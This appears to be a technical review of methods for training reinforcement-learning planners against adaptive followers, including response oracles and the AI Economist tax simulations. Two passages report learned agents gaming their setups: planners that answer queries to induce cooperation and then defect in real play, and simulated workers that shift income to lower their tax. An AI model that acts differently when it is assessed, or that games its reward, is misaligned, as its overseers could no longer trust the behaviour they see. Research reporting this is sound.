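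Their small two-player game shows the value of the response term. A follower repeatedly chooses between two routes, and the planner gets a reward of 1 each time the follower takes the first. Both routes give the follower 1 at the start. The first route then gives the follower 2 more with probability *p*, which the planner chooses, and otherwise subtracts 1. It takes three moves when it gives the extra 2 and two moves otherwise, while the second route always takes two. The planner wants *p* to be low so that the follower returns sooner, but if *p* is too low, the follower will switch to the second route.

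Ignoring discounting, the follower earns 3*p* in 2 + *p* moves on the first route and 1 in 2 moves on the second, so it earns the same per move on both when *p* = 0.4. The two comparison methods, which left out the response term, ended up with *p* at about 0.4, and the follower took the first route only 47 per cent of the time. The covariance method ended up with *p* at about 0.53, and the follower took the first route almost every time. By the same arithmetic, the planner earns about 0.40 per move when *p* is 0.53 and 0.21 when *p* is 0.4.

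In a third test, the planner adjusted eight settings for insulation and airflow in a building with four heating zones. The covariance method again improved fastest. A planner that used only the frozen slope also made steady progress, because its objective and the heating controller's were largely the same.

In all these tests, the planner could read the follower's policy and values directly. Kudo and colleagues argue that a planner could often estimate them from behaviour, but they leave hidden followers and followers that learn imperfectly for future work.

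### Penalising the reward a follower gives up

Another approach treats the follower's behaviour as something the planner can choose, and subtracts a penalty when the chosen behaviour isn't a best response. The planner maximises

*J*(θ, *g*) − λ × (highest possible *F* under θ − *F*(θ, *g*))

over θ and *g* together. The part in brackets is the follower's regret. For the original worker, whose best response is 1 − *t* hours, it is (1 − *t* − *h*)²/2. The solution is then *t* = *h* = λ/(2λ − 1).

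| Penalty weight λ | Tax rate | Hours the planner assumes | Revenue it expects | Revenue after the worker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.327 | 0.245 |
| 10 | 0.526 | 0.526 | 0.277 | 0.249 |
| 100 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.253 | 0.250 |

With a weight of 1, the planner predicts that a worker will work a full unit of hours and keep none of the income. Raising the weight to 10 brings revenue to within 1 per cent of the best possible, though the planner still overestimates its revenue by about 11 per cent.

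At each tax rate, the planner compares the worker's best response with the slightly longer hours the planner would prefer, so it never has to calculate how the best response changes. The difference is *t*/λ hours, and multiplying it by −λ gives the response term, −*t*. In reinforcement learning, the planner can get both behaviours by ordinary training, one on the follower's reward alone and the other on a mixture of the follower's and planner's rewards.

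Shen and colleagues prove that if the planner's reward lies between −*C*/2 and *C*/2, setting the weight λ to *C*/*e* keeps the follower's regret below about *e* at the best solution. For the tax, *C* is 2, so the bound gives a weight of 200 for a regret of 0.01, but a weight of 4 already brings regret down to about 0.01. A very large weight isn't a safe default, because the number of updates in their convergence guarantee grows roughly in proportion to λ. For followers with an entropy bonus, they also design a second penalty, based on the value of each action in each state, for which the required weight grows only with 1/√*e*.

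### Penalties when the followers compete

When two followers compete, the planner has no single best response to compare their behaviour with. Zheng, King and Lu's method, PANDA, handles the case where the planner designs the rewards of a zero-sum game between them. For any pair of behaviours, it adds up how much each follower could gain by switching to its best response to the other's behaviour. PANDA uses this total, which is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, as the penalty. An entropy bonus ensures that the game has only one equilibrium.

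PANDA provably finds a point where the slope of the planner's original objective is close to zero. The guarantee for Shen and colleagues' earlier method, which addressed the same setting, concerned the penalised objective. With PANDA, halving the average squared slope takes about twice as many planner updates and eight times as many samples. The proof assumes that each rival stores its policy as a table and that the penalised objective has no flat spots away from its best value. A designer can't easily check the second assumption.

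In a random game with five states and three actions for each rival, PANDA gave the planner more reward than three other methods and nearly as much as one that used exact hypergradients. With a penalty weight of 1, the planner's measured reward was high but the rivals were far from equilibrium, much as in the tax table. Weights of 4 and 10 brought the rivals almost to equilibrium, with slightly less reward for the planner at 10 than at 4.

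Zheng, King and Lu also simulated a guard and an intruder on a 5 × 5 grid. The winner received a reward of 10 and the loser −10. The planner gave the guard small extra rewards to keep it out of six restricted cells while it still tried to catch the intruder. For the same number of sampled games, PANDA led to the fewest visits to those cells, and it also did best on a 20 × 20 grid. Each result averages only three runs.

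### Where a constrained search ends up

Wei and colleagues have the same aim but treat the followers' regret as a constraint, so the designer doesn't choose a fixed λ. Their algorithm recalculates λ at every step, making it just large enough that the step reduces the followers' regret at a required minimum rate. The planner needs a full model of each follower's problem.

If the planner pays a follower for taking an action in some state, each extra unit of payment raises the follower's reward by how often it takes that action there, with later visits counting for less. This frequency is the slope of the reward with respect to the payment, and the algorithm compares its value under the proposed behaviour with its value under the best response.

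In the main experiment, two robots moved around a 6 × 6 grid. Each earned 10 for reaching its preferred goal and 8 for reaching a less desirable one. The planner earned the most when both robots went to less desirable goals, and it could pay them to do so. All three runs began with payments of 2 to each robot but used different initial policies.

| Robots' initial policies | Final payments | Planner's final objective |
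|---|---|---|
| Best responses to the initial payments | 1.62 and 1.82 | 0.07 |
| What the planner wanted | 3.23 and 4.36 | 8.94 |
| One likely to do what the planner wanted, one unlikely | 3.23 and 0.51 | 1.75 |

In every run, the robots ended up with almost no regret, which is what the algorithm is proven to achieve. But in the first run, the algorithm still missed nearly all of the possible reward. When payments are too small to change a robot's behaviour, paying slightly more costs the planner money and gains it nothing, so following the slope leads the planner to pay less. In the successful run, the planner's payments came to only 0.76 after weighting by 0.1.

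Wei and colleagues also give an example small enough to solve by hand. One follower changes its behaviour for a payment of 1 and the other for a payment of 2. The planner earns 5 if either changes and 6 if both do. The search can stop at no payments, which leaves the planner with 0, at the payment of 1 alone, which leaves 4, or at either the payment of 2 alone or both payments, which leave 3. A designer should therefore run such a search from several starting points, including one where followers already do what the planner wants. From that starting point, the search has to find payments that keep them doing it.

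### A rule for steering followers to a target

The social-gradient method of Vasileiou and colleagues needs neither the followers' rewards nor an estimate of their response. It applies when the planner cares only about the followers' actions and can set a separate charge on each one. The planner repeatedly updates every charge by

new charge = old charge + step × (change in social cost per unit of that action).

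For example, suppose the planner wants the original worker to put in 0.7 hours and measures social cost as (*h* − 0.7)²/2. It raises the tax when hours are above 0.7 and lowers it when they are below. The tax settles at 0.3, and the planner doesn't need to know the worker's cost of effort.

With several followers, a charge on one also affects the others. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that the rule still lowers social cost if each follower's costs depend strongly enough on its own action relative to the others' actions. The two factories meet this condition. If each one's marginal cost instead included 1.5 times the other's usage, the response formula would predict that a higher charge on the first factory raises its usage, and the rule could move the charges in the wrong direction.

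The planner doesn't have to wait for followers to settle, provided it adjusts the charges more and more slowly relative to their learning. The followers can use any learning rule that reliably reaches equilibrium under fixed charges. However, the proof assumes that social cost is smooth and bowl-shaped, and that the planner knows a safe region to keep the charges in.

In the main simulation, five players in a network each chose a number between −2 and 2. The charges converged to the optimum from 100 random starting points, both when players moved toward equilibrium and when they moved toward their individual best responses. A second simulation had two players whose costs depended on the difference between their actions. When the planner learned at a speed too close to theirs, the charges were distorted because the players had not finished adjusting. Progress was slow when the planner learned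 much more slowly than the players.

The rule doesn't work for a planner whose objective is revenue, because revenue depends on the charge as well as on the action. An extra hour of work is always worth *t* to such a planner, so the rule would keep cutting the tax to encourage more hours until the rate reached zero.

### What each method needs to observe

A planner that sees only its own reward has to compare trial policies. This works with any follower that settles, but it can take far more data than the covariance method. Suppose the planner wants to estimate the slope for the random worker at a tax rate of 0.3, with a standard error of 10 per cent. The covariance method needs about 160 days of observations if the planner knows how random the worker is. Comparing rates of 0.2 and 0.4 takes about 500 days and gives a slope of 0.58 instead of 0.594. Comparing 0.29 and 0.31 removes almost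 all of that bias but takes about 38,000 days, because the difference in revenue is tiny compared with the daily variation. These figures exclude the time the worker needs to adapt to each new rate.

| What the planner has | Suitable method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Follower model with known curvature | Implicit differentiation | Costly for large followers, and the inverse may not exist |
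| Follower model with a known learning rule | Meta-gradient | Misses part of the response if it follows too few steps |
| Follower model it can train repeatedly | Penalty or constraint | Result can depend on the penalty weight or starting point |
| Trajectories, with restarts from any state | Hyper Policy Gradient Descent | Needs a follower with known randomness |
| Trajectories without restarts | Covariance method | Needs known randomness and the follower's values |
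| Followers' actions, with a separate charge on each | Social gradient | Cannot take account of revenue |
| Only its own reward | Comparing trial policies | Needs many trials |

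## Train the planner against followers that can already respond to any policy

Comparing trial policies is slow partly because the followers have to adapt again to each one. A designer with a simulator can avoid most of this delay by training a follower in advance to respond to any policy it might face. The planner can then try thousands of policies without waiting for the followers to adapt.

*Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2023) gives a general framework for training a planner this way. It centres on a *response oracle*, which is any procedure that takes a planner's policy and returns the followers' best response. The formula 1 − *t* is a response oracle for the worker in the tax example. Training a new worker from scratch at every tax rate would be another, but much slower.

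### Two conditions for a Stackelberg equilibrium

Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that the planner's best policy and the followers' response to it form a Stackelberg equilibrium if training meets two conditions:

- For every policy the planner tries, the followers best-respond to that policy.
- The planner's score for a policy is the reward it earns against that response, and nothing else.

The score is then the reduced objective, so the result follows almost directly from the definition, but some well-known methods don't meet the conditions. The AI Economist breaks the first condition by changing its tax policy before the workers have finished adapting. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) breaks the second by counting the planner's reward while followers are still learning.

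If several followers have more than one equilibrium, the oracle also determines which one they play. The planner's policy is then best only for that equilibrium.

### Queries before play

The two conditions give the planner the right target, but a planner that uses reinforcement learning may still miss it. From its side, followers can behave differently from one episode to the next for no visible reason. Gerstgrasser and Parkes therefore make the followers' adaptation part of the planner's own episode, which has two parts:

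1. The oracle queries the planner. Each query presents a situation and records the action the planner takes in it. The planner earns nothing for these answers.
2. The followers' response is now fixed. The planner and followers play the real game, and the planner earns its usual reward.

The rules of this longer episode stay the same throughout training. Followers still respond differently to different policies, but now because the planner gave different answers earlier in the episode. So the planner has an ordinary learning problem, with one learner and a fixed environment.

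This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) because the planner can't see part of the state, namely what the followers have learned. Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues built one for followers that learn by playing against the planner in *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022). Gerstgrasser and Parkes extend it to any oracle that works by queries.

In the tax example, the queries add the worker's response to the slope the planner learns from. Suppose the planner answers the query with a rate *t*₁, so the worker chooses 1 − *t*₁ hours. In the real game the planner sets a slightly different rate *t*₂, because it is exploring, and collects *t*₂(1 − *t*₁). Revenue rises by 1 − *t*₁ per unit increase in *t*₂, which is the frozen slope, and falls by *t*₂ per unit increase in *t*₁, which is the response term. Both rates come from the same policy, so the learner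 adds the two effects and gets the full slope, *h* − *t*.

The queries carry no reward, but a learning update that omits them keeps only the frozen slope. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that such an update can point in the wrong direction, and they give a small game in which it does. The planner plays 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The follower sees one sampled answer and copies it. The planner earns 2 if the follower plays 1 and loses 1 if it plays 1 itself, so its average reward is 2*p* − *p* = *p*, which is highest at *p* = 1. Over 25 runs that started at *p* = 0.5, planners that learned from both the queries and the real game ended at 0.989 on average, and planners that learned only from the real game ended at 0.011.

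### Why an instant response can stop the planner learning

Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that standard reinforcement learning can fail to find the best policy if the follower best-responds at once, without queries, and the planner sees only the real game. This can happen even though both conditions still hold. Their proof uses a variant of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect.

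| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| Planner cooperates | Planner 0, follower −1 | Planner −2, follower 0 |
| Planner defects | Planner −1, follower −3 | Planner −3, follower −2 |

In any single round, the follower gains 1 by defecting and the planner gains 1 by cooperating, whatever the other does. Each player remembers only the other's last move, so the planner's policy consists of an opening move, a response to cooperation, and a response to defection.

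| After cooperation | After defection | Follower's best response | Planner's reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Always defect | −2 |
| Cooperate | Defect | Always cooperate | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | Always defect | −2 |
| Defect | Defect | Always defect | −3 |

The best policy is to copy the follower's last move, known as tit-for-tat. The threat to defect in return is what keeps the follower cooperating. But the planner can't learn this threat from the real game:

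1. Under tit-for-tat, the follower always cooperates. The planner never has to retaliate, so it has no experience of retaliation leading to a good result.
2. The planner sees defections only under the other three policies. The follower has already responded to the whole policy, so it defects again whatever the planner does in that round. Cooperating then earns −2 and retaliating earns −3.
3. The planner concludes that it should cooperate after a defection, and gives up the threat.
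4. The follower best-responds by always defecting, and the planner's reward falls from 0 to −2 a round.

More exploration doesn't help, because an occasional random retaliation doesn't change how the follower responds to the policy. The planner still judges an action with the follower's behaviour held fixed, as it does when it follows the frozen slope.

With queries, the oracle queries the planner for its action after a defection. If the planner's response is to defect, both players cooperate in the game that follows, and the planner gets 0 over ten rounds. If its response is to cooperate, the follower defects throughout and the planner gets −20. The planner can now learn how threatening to defect affects its reward.

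The proof covers Q-learning and a basic method that follows the slope of the reward, but not *evolution strategies*, which make random changes to a whole policy and compare total rewards. When Gerstgrasser and Parkes hid the queries from the planner in an experiment, evolution strategies still worked, while reinforcement learning failed at every learning rate tested.

### Training the follower on random policies

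An episode is very long if the follower has to learn from scratch during the queries. Gerstgrasser and Parkes instead train one follower before the planner starts learning. In each training game, they pick a random planner policy, ask it a fixed set of questions and add the answers to the follower's input. The follower learns to play well given those answers. (They see a rudimentary form of this idea in the AI Economist's curriculum.)

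They then freeze the follower and train the planner. Each episode starts with the same questions, and the follower immediately uses the answers to choose its behaviour. In the tax example, a worker trained on random rates, with the rate as an input, would learn the formula 1 − *t*. The planner could then try any rate without retraining the worker.

The tests used 12 two-player games with two actions per player, including the prisoner's dilemma. Each game lasted ten rounds, and both players remembered only the previous round. The planner could therefore face five situations: the opening move and the four possible results of the previous round. Five questions, one for each situation, described its policy completely, and there were only 32 policies that didn't randomise.

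| Method | Steps in the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Follower trained in advance | About 50,000, including the follower's training | At or very near the best possible reward in all 12 games |
| Stackelberg POMDP with a Q-learning follower | At least 500,000 | Most of the harder games still far from the best reward after 2 million |
| Good Shepherd with evolution strategies | 1.28 billion | About the same final reward as the first method |

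The Q-learning method comes from *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022), and Gerstgrasser and Parkes ran their own version of it. After training, they froze their planner and trained the follower further against it. The follower didn't improve, which suggests that it was already best-responding.

The figure of 1.28 billion steps exaggerates the advantage over Good Shepherd because it covers that method's entire training run. It comes from multiplying 10,000 planner updates by 256 variations of the policy, 50 follower learning steps and ten rounds. Balaguer and colleagues did not publish learning curves, so their planner may have reached its final reward much earlier. They also had a version that calculates gradients directly, which Gerstgrasser and Parkes estimate used the equivalent of at least 5 million steps. That is still 100 times as many as Gerstgrasser and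 Parkes's method needed, and the direct version also requires a differentiable model of the game and the follower's learning.

### An ammunition market in an Atari game

The matrix games are tiny, so Gerstgrasser and Parkes also tried the method on the Atari game *Space Invaders*. A seller receives bullets one at a time and can fire each one or offer it to a buyer. The seller earns 0.1 for each alien it shoots and the buyer earns 1, so their combined earnings are higher if the buyer does the shooting. The player who leads should be able to take most of that gain. With five possible prices, the planner learned the best price both as the seller and as the buyer.

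Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with continuous prices and 25 planners in each role. Every planner began with a price of 0.5.

| Who leads | Average price | Seller's reward | Buyer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 0.656 | 3.28 | 1.02 |
| Buyer | 0.235 | 1.17 | 2.43 |

In both cases, the seller earned almost exactly five times the price, so it must have sold nearly every bullet. The total reward was lower when the buyer led because it hit fewer aliens, about 3.6 compared with 4.3.

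All 25 planners in a role trained against the same follower, so the experiment doesn't show how much the results would vary with a different follower. The seller was also harder to train as a follower than the buyer. In early runs, its prices did not reliably change with the buyer's announced limits, and the researchers had to design a special network for it. A follower that ignores the planner's answers can't serve as an oracle, so a designer should check its responses before training the planner. In this experiment, the trained buyer did respond to price, buying all five bullets at prices up to 0.5 and none at a price of 1.

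### Counting reward while followers learn

In Good Shepherd, followers start with random policies and take a fixed number of learning steps under one planner policy. The planner's score is its total reward over all those steps. This favours policies that followers learn to respond to quickly, even if another policy would earn more reward once followers had adapted.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues show the effect in a game where the planner and follower each choose A or B. If both choose A, the planner earns 2 and the follower 0.001. If both choose B, the planner earns 1 and the follower 2. If they choose differently, the follower earns nothing and the planner loses 5.

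The planner should commit to A, since the follower's best response is then A. But the follower gains so little from A that it is slow to learn to choose it. The follower has ten practice games before the real one. If the planner counts all 11 games, committing to A is worth 22, less 7 for each game in which the follower still chooses B. Committing to B is worth up to 11, so two wrong choices by the follower are enough to make B look better.

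All 25 planners learned to choose A when they counted only the final game, but none did when they also counted the practice games. Without the penalty for choosing differently, 5 of 25 learned to choose A.

Balaguer and colleagues wanted to count the reward during learning, because institutions deal with people who keep adapting. If people take ten years to adjust to a tax, a government has good reason to care about those years. Their planner's objective therefore differs from the reduced one, and the planner's best policy may not be a Stackelberg equilibrium.

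They also tested a planner on people. In each group of four, people received different amounts of money and chose how much to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60 per cent. The planner divided the fund and tried to raise the group's total payout. If it divided the fund equally, a person would get back only 0.4 for each unit they put in, so they would do better to contribute nothing.

The planner had trained on simulated people who took ten learning steps, and the real groups played ten rounds. Across 236 groups, its rule led to higher payouts than dividing the fund equally, at random or in proportion to contributions. However, many people dropped out, and the program replaced their choices with random ones. The researchers excluded the random choices, 39 per cent of the total, from the analysis, but the remaining players had still reacted to them.

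### The planner must act the same in queries and in play

The query method works only if the planner's answers match what it later does. If the planner can tell the two parts of the episode apart, it can answer the queries according to one policy and then follow a different one.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this in a five-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and defecting against a cooperator gives 0. Planners that couldn't tell queries from the real game averaged −0.8 a round. A planner gets that score by defecting once at the start and then playing tit-for-tat, which earns 0 in the first round and −1 in each of the other four. Other planners received a flag showing whether they were in the queries or the real game. They answered the queries in a way that made the follower cooperate, then defected in every round of the real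 game and averaged 0. This higher score is misleading because the follower had responded to a policy that the planner never played.

Even without a flag, a network that sees the step number could learn to recognise queries, because they always come first. Gerstgrasser and Parkes warn that a planner with memory could do this too, unless the designer resets its memory between queries. The training algorithm can safely use the step number to estimate future reward, as long as the policy never receives it.

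The planner and follower can get stuck on the follower's preferred choice if the follower keeps what it has learned when the policy changes, as Gerstgrasser and Parkes found in a game with choices A and B. Once the follower has learned B, a planner that switches to A loses reward at first and has little reason to persist. Zrnic and colleagues do let the follower keep what it has learned, which a designer may want to do to save time.

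### When a few answers don't describe the policy

The planner's answers to five questions describe its policy completely in the matrix games. They don't in the Atari game, because the planner also has to move and shoot, and the follower learned only its five prices or price limits. This was enough in the 2026 version because the seller and buyer played separate copies of *Space Invaders* and affected each other only through trade. A follower whose reward depended on the planner's movements would need a much longer description. Gerstgrasser and Parkes suggest it could instead infer the policy from what it has observed, but they did not test this.

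The follower also can't infer the probabilities in a randomised policy from one answer. In Garrido-Merchán's game, randomising could give the planner an average reward of up to 3.5. If the follower sees only one sampled answer, it plays X after A and Y after B, so the planner's average reward is 3 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of playing A. The planner then does best by always playing B, which gives a reward of 3. More samples would help but would make the episode longer.

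Even with a complete description, a trained follower may not respond perfectly. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) measures this error as the follower's regret and notes that it can make the planner's actual reward differ from the reduced objective. Near a tie, as in Garrido-Merchán's game, even a tiny regret can greatly reduce the planner's reward. A planner that searches thousands of policies may also find ones that do well only because the follower responds badly to them.

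### Several followers

Followers that affect one another are harder to train in advance, because each one's best response depends on the others. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave such training for future work. When there are several followers, they instead let the followers learn during the queries in every episode.

In one experiment, the planner was an online platform that chose which of two sellers to show customers. The sellers set prices by Q-learning, which can lead them to keep prices high without agreeing to do so. Their costs were either 1.0 or 1.5, and the platform couldn't see which. For each display rule the platform tried, both sellers learned from scratch at each cost.

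| Display rule | Average benefit to customers |
|---|---|
| Best rule from a random search of 10,000 | 0.464 |
| Show any seller priced at 1.55 or less | 0.643 |
| Learned rules, average of 25 runs | 0.697 |
| Simple rule that rewards the cheaper seller | 0.736 |
| Best learned rules | 0.755 |

The simple rule shows both sellers if neither charges more than about 1.31. If either does, it shows only the cheaper seller, or both if they tie, but it shows neither if both charge more than 1.55. On average, the learned rules did worse than the simple rule, and five of the 25 runs did worse than the fixed limit of 1.55. The best learned rules did better than the simple rule because they led the sellers to the lower price more reliably. With the low cost, one of them did so in all 25 tests, compared with 20 of 25 for the simple rule.

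Another experiment used followers that report private information. The planner sold one item to one of two buyers and tried to give it to whoever valued it most. Each buyer first sent one of two labels, which the planner could use to choose prices and the order of its offers. During the queries, the buyers learned which labels to send, until neither could gain more than 0.05 by always sending the same label. In the smallest case, all 25 planners reached the highest possible average value of 0.44, while the best method without labels gets 0.38. With six possible values for each buyer, the planners' best results averaged 0.684, compared with 0.650 without labels and a maximum of 0.694.

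*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) trains a response oracle for several followers in advance. The oracle is a neural network that takes the payoffs of any game up to a certain size and predicts an equilibrium. The planner adjusts the payoffs using the gradient of its objective, computed through the frozen network, so it needs no queries. One trained planner handled games with 2 to 16 actions per player, in tasks such as designing contracts and scheduling machines.

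These are one-shot games, in which followers act once and at the same time. When a game has several equilibria, the network selects the most random one, which gives the planner a single response. Real followers might settle on a different equilibrium. The method also relies on followers being able to coordinate through a shared signal or their history of play.

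## Keep deep reinforcement learning stable: the AI Economist tax experiments

Training followers in advance is hard when many of them affect one another and a few answers cannot describe the planner's policy. Both are true when a government taxes an economy with trade. In the AI Economist experiments, Zheng and colleagues instead trained the planner and the workers at the same time, using deep reinforcement learning, which represents policies with neural networks. This training easily becomes unstable, and much of their method is meant to keep it stable.

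### A small economy with trade

The economy, called Gather-Trade-Build, is a grid of 25 by 25 squares for four workers, or 40 by 40 for ten. Workers walk around the grid, collect wood and stone, and trade both in a shared market. A worker with one unit of each can build a house, which earns it between 10 and 30 coins depending on its building skill. If a worker has *C* coins and has done *L* units of labour so far, its utility is

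(*C*^0.77 − 1)/0.77 − *L*.

Each extra coin is therefore worth a little less than the one before. In the settings that Zheng and colleagues published in 2021, walking one square takes 0.21 units of labour, collecting a resource takes another 0.21, trading takes 0.05, and building a house takes 2.1.

A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. It can choose any multiple of 5 per cent from 0 to 100, which gives about 1.8 billion possible schedules. Workers see the new rates immediately and pay at the end of the year, when the government divides the revenue equally among them.

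Zheng and colleagues trained each planner to maximize one of two objectives. The first, utilitarian welfare, is an average of the workers' utilities that gives more weight to workers with low incomes. The second, equality times productivity, is the workers' total income multiplied by a measure of equality, which is 1 if everyone has the same amount of money and 0 if one worker has it all.

At each step, the planner's reward is the change in its objective, so the rewards add up to the total change over the ten years. But training discounts rewards by a factor of 0.998 per step, so a gain in the last step counts only about 0.135 times as much as the same gain at the start. Training therefore somewhat favors early gains over later ones.

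### How beginners learn to stop working

A new worker's network chooses actions almost at random, so the worker walks a long way and builds little. Suppose the worker earns the minimum of 10 coins for its first house. There are four workers and a flat tax rate, and the other three earn nothing, so the worker gets back a quarter of its own tax. The table below shows how far it can walk before the house leaves it worse off than doing nothing.

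| Tax rate | Coins after tax and redistribution | Utility from those coins | Squares the worker can walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 7.6 | 24 |
| 50% | 6.25 | 5.3 | 13 |
| 100% | 2.5 | 2.6 | 0 |

A worker that wanders at random can easily walk further than this. Most of what it tries then lowers its reward, so it learns to avoid the loss by standing still. The learning method uses only experience from the current policy, so a worker that has stopped working gets no more evidence that building can raise its reward.

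The planner then has nothing to learn from either. If nobody earns any income, every tax schedule gives the same result.

High taxes can cause this failure even when they are temporary. A planner that is still exploring sets rates at random, and in 2020 Zheng and colleagues found this especially harmful at the start of training. A worker may choose an action that would be right under a low tax and still end up worse off because the planner happens to be trying a high one.

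### Training in stages

*Curriculum learning* means starting with an easy version of a problem and gradually making it harder. Zheng and colleagues used it for labour costs first and then for taxes.

There is no tax for the first 50 million steps, while the cost of labour rises slowly to its full level. (The 2021 version gives this length in its text but lists 25 million steps in its settings.) When labour costs a tenth of its final amount, the beginner in the table can walk about 350 squares before an untaxed house makes a loss. This gives the beginner time to learn that houses are worth building before the cost of labour gets too high.

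The workers then train for another billion steps with taxes. At first, the planner cannot set any rate above 10 per cent, but this cap rises to 100 per cent over 27 million steps. A planner that picks rates at random sets an average tax of 5 per cent under the initial cap and 50 per cent without a cap.

During this period, the training also forces the planner to stay random. It uses *entropy regularisation*, which means giving the learner an entropy bonus like the one used earlier for followers. The bonus is a weight multiplied by the policy's entropy,

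−Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each action and the sum runs over all actions. The entropy is 0 if the planner always picks the same rate for a bracket, and about 3.04 if it picks all 21 rates equally often.

In the single-worker tax example, revenue is 0.25 at a tax rate of 0.5 and zero at a rate of 0. With a weight of 1, the planner does best by choosing 0.5 only 1.3 times as often as 0. With a weight of 0.1, it chooses 0.5 about 12 times as often, and with a weight of 0.01 it almost never chooses 0.

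Zheng and colleagues start with a large weight on the planner's entropy bonus and reduce it over 50 million steps. The planner in effect began to improve its taxes after about 30 million steps, shortly after the cap on tax rates had reached 100 per cent. The workers also have an entropy bonus, which stops them from settling on one way of working too early.

The workers also learn faster than the planner. Both use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that limits how much a policy can change in one update. The workers' learning rate is three times the planner's, and they make 40 updates from each batch of experience while the planner makes 4.

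### What the workers gain from random taxes

Each worker's network takes the current tax rates as inputs, so a trained worker can change its behaviour as soon as the tax changes, without learning anything new. The planner evaluates a tax over the next few hundred steps, in which the networks barely change, so it can measure only the part of the response that the workers have already learned.

A planner that misses part of the workers' response to a tax sets the tax too high, as it does when it measures revenue too soon. For example, if the single worker makes only half the right adjustment to an unfamiliar rate, the planner settles at 0.67 instead of 0.5.

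Random taxes give the workers practice at many different rates before the planner starts to rely on their responses. The entropy bonus therefore helps the planner explore and also helps train the workers, much like the random policies that Gerstgrasser and Parkes later used to train a follower in advance.

The order of the stages mattered. When Zheng and colleagues reduced the planner's entropy bonus too quickly, the planner began learning too early and failed to improve its objective. They suggest that the workers' poor behaviour distorted its reward. For example, a planner that tries a low tax before the workers have learned to earn well may see little income and wrongly attribute that to the tax.

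Even with these measures, welfare fell while taxes were being phased in and the planner was still acting randomly, and it fluctuated considerably early in training. It eventually rose above the welfare under the other tax systems in the experiments.

### The Saez formula

Zheng and colleagues compared their planner against no tax, a version of the 2018 US federal income tax, and the 2001 Saez formula. The Saez formula gives the best tax rate at each income level in a simple economy where people decide once how much to work.

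To derive it, suppose the government slightly raises the tax rate τ on a narrow band of income around *z*. Let *w* be the width of the band, *d* the rise in the rate, and *M* the number of people who earn more than *z*. These people pay *Mwd* more in tax. The government returns the money equally to everyone, and a coin returned this way is worth 1 on average. A coin taken from people above *z* costs only *G*, because they are richer. The net gain is

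(1 − *G*)*Mwd*.

But people inside the band now keep less of any extra income, so they earn less. If there are *f* people per coin of income, the band contains *fw* people. Each cuts their income by *ezd*/(1 − τ), where *e* is the elasticity, and the government loses a share τ of that. The total loss is

*fw* × τ*ezd*/(1 − τ).

At the best tax rate, the gain equals the loss. Writing *a* for *zf*/*M*, which compares the number of people near *z* with the number above it, gives

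τ = (1 − *G*)/(1 − *G* + *ae*).

If *G* is 0 and *a* is 1, this is the revenue formula 1/(1 + *e*) from earlier. The government can calculate *G* and *a* from the distribution of incomes, once it has decided how much weight to give rich and poor people. The elasticity is harder to calculate because it depends on how people would respond to a tax they haven't faced.

Zheng and colleagues can check their training against the formula. They built a one-step economy with 100 workers whose hourly wages ranged from about 1 to 159. The effort of working *l* hours lowers a worker's utility by 0.0005*l*^3.5, so the worker's best hours are proportional to (1 − τ)^0.4. Every worker therefore has an elasticity of about 0.4, and no worker's choice affects another's best hours. This economy is very close to the one the formula assumes.

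The learned tax schedule was almost the same as the Saez schedule and produced almost the same welfare. Welfare was much lower with no tax or with the US schedule. Joint training can therefore recover a known optimum, at least if followers don't interact. The test doesn't show that it can find the best tax in the larger economy, where a worker's income depends on what others buy and sell and nobody knows the best tax.

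### Results in the larger economy

Zheng and colleagues used six versions of Gather-Trade-Build. In two of them, one with four workers and one with ten, everyone could move between all parts of the map. In the other four, water split the map in half, and only some of the ten workers could reach both wood and stone.

| Map open to all workers | Gain over Saez in utilitarian welfare | Gain over Saez in equality times productivity |
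|---|---|---|
| 4 workers | 8% | 12% |
| 10 workers | 2% | 8.6% |

The learned taxes gave the highest welfare in all six versions. The differences were statistically significant except in one case, where the US schedule did about as well on equality times productivity.

The gains in equality times productivity look larger partly because the Saez formula, the baseline, maximises a weighted sum of utilities instead. The US schedule often did better than Saez on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. For the ten-worker economy, utilitarian welfare is a fairer comparison, and the gain there is only 2 per cent.

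In 2020, Zheng and colleagues reported a gain of 16 per cent over the Saez tax in equality times productivity with four workers. In that version, they estimated the elasticity for the Saez formula from the workers' past incomes. In 2022, they tried a range of elasticities and used the one that gave the highest welfare, which made the Saez tax a stronger baseline. Some of the earlier gain may have come from a poor estimate of the elasticity, although they also changed other parts of the simulation.

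The learned schedule for four workers has an unusual shape, with the highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest on the brackets on either side. The US rates rise with income, while the Saez rates fall in this economy because it has few very high earners. Zheng and colleagues say they cannot give an intuitive explanation for the learned schedules, which also differ from map to map. This would be a serious obstacle for a real government, which has to justify its taxes to taxpayers.

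### Tax gaming

Workers with high incomes learned to pay less tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others. Zheng and colleagues call this *tax gaming*. It is different from tax evasion, which isn't possible in the simulation because workers can't hide their income.

Gaming the tax schedule saves a worker money when the tax rate falls as income rises. The table shows the total tax under two made-up schedules for a worker that earns 200 coins over two years.

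| Income in each year | 50% on the first 100 coins, then 10% | 10% on the first 100 coins, then 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 200 and 0 | 60 | 60 |

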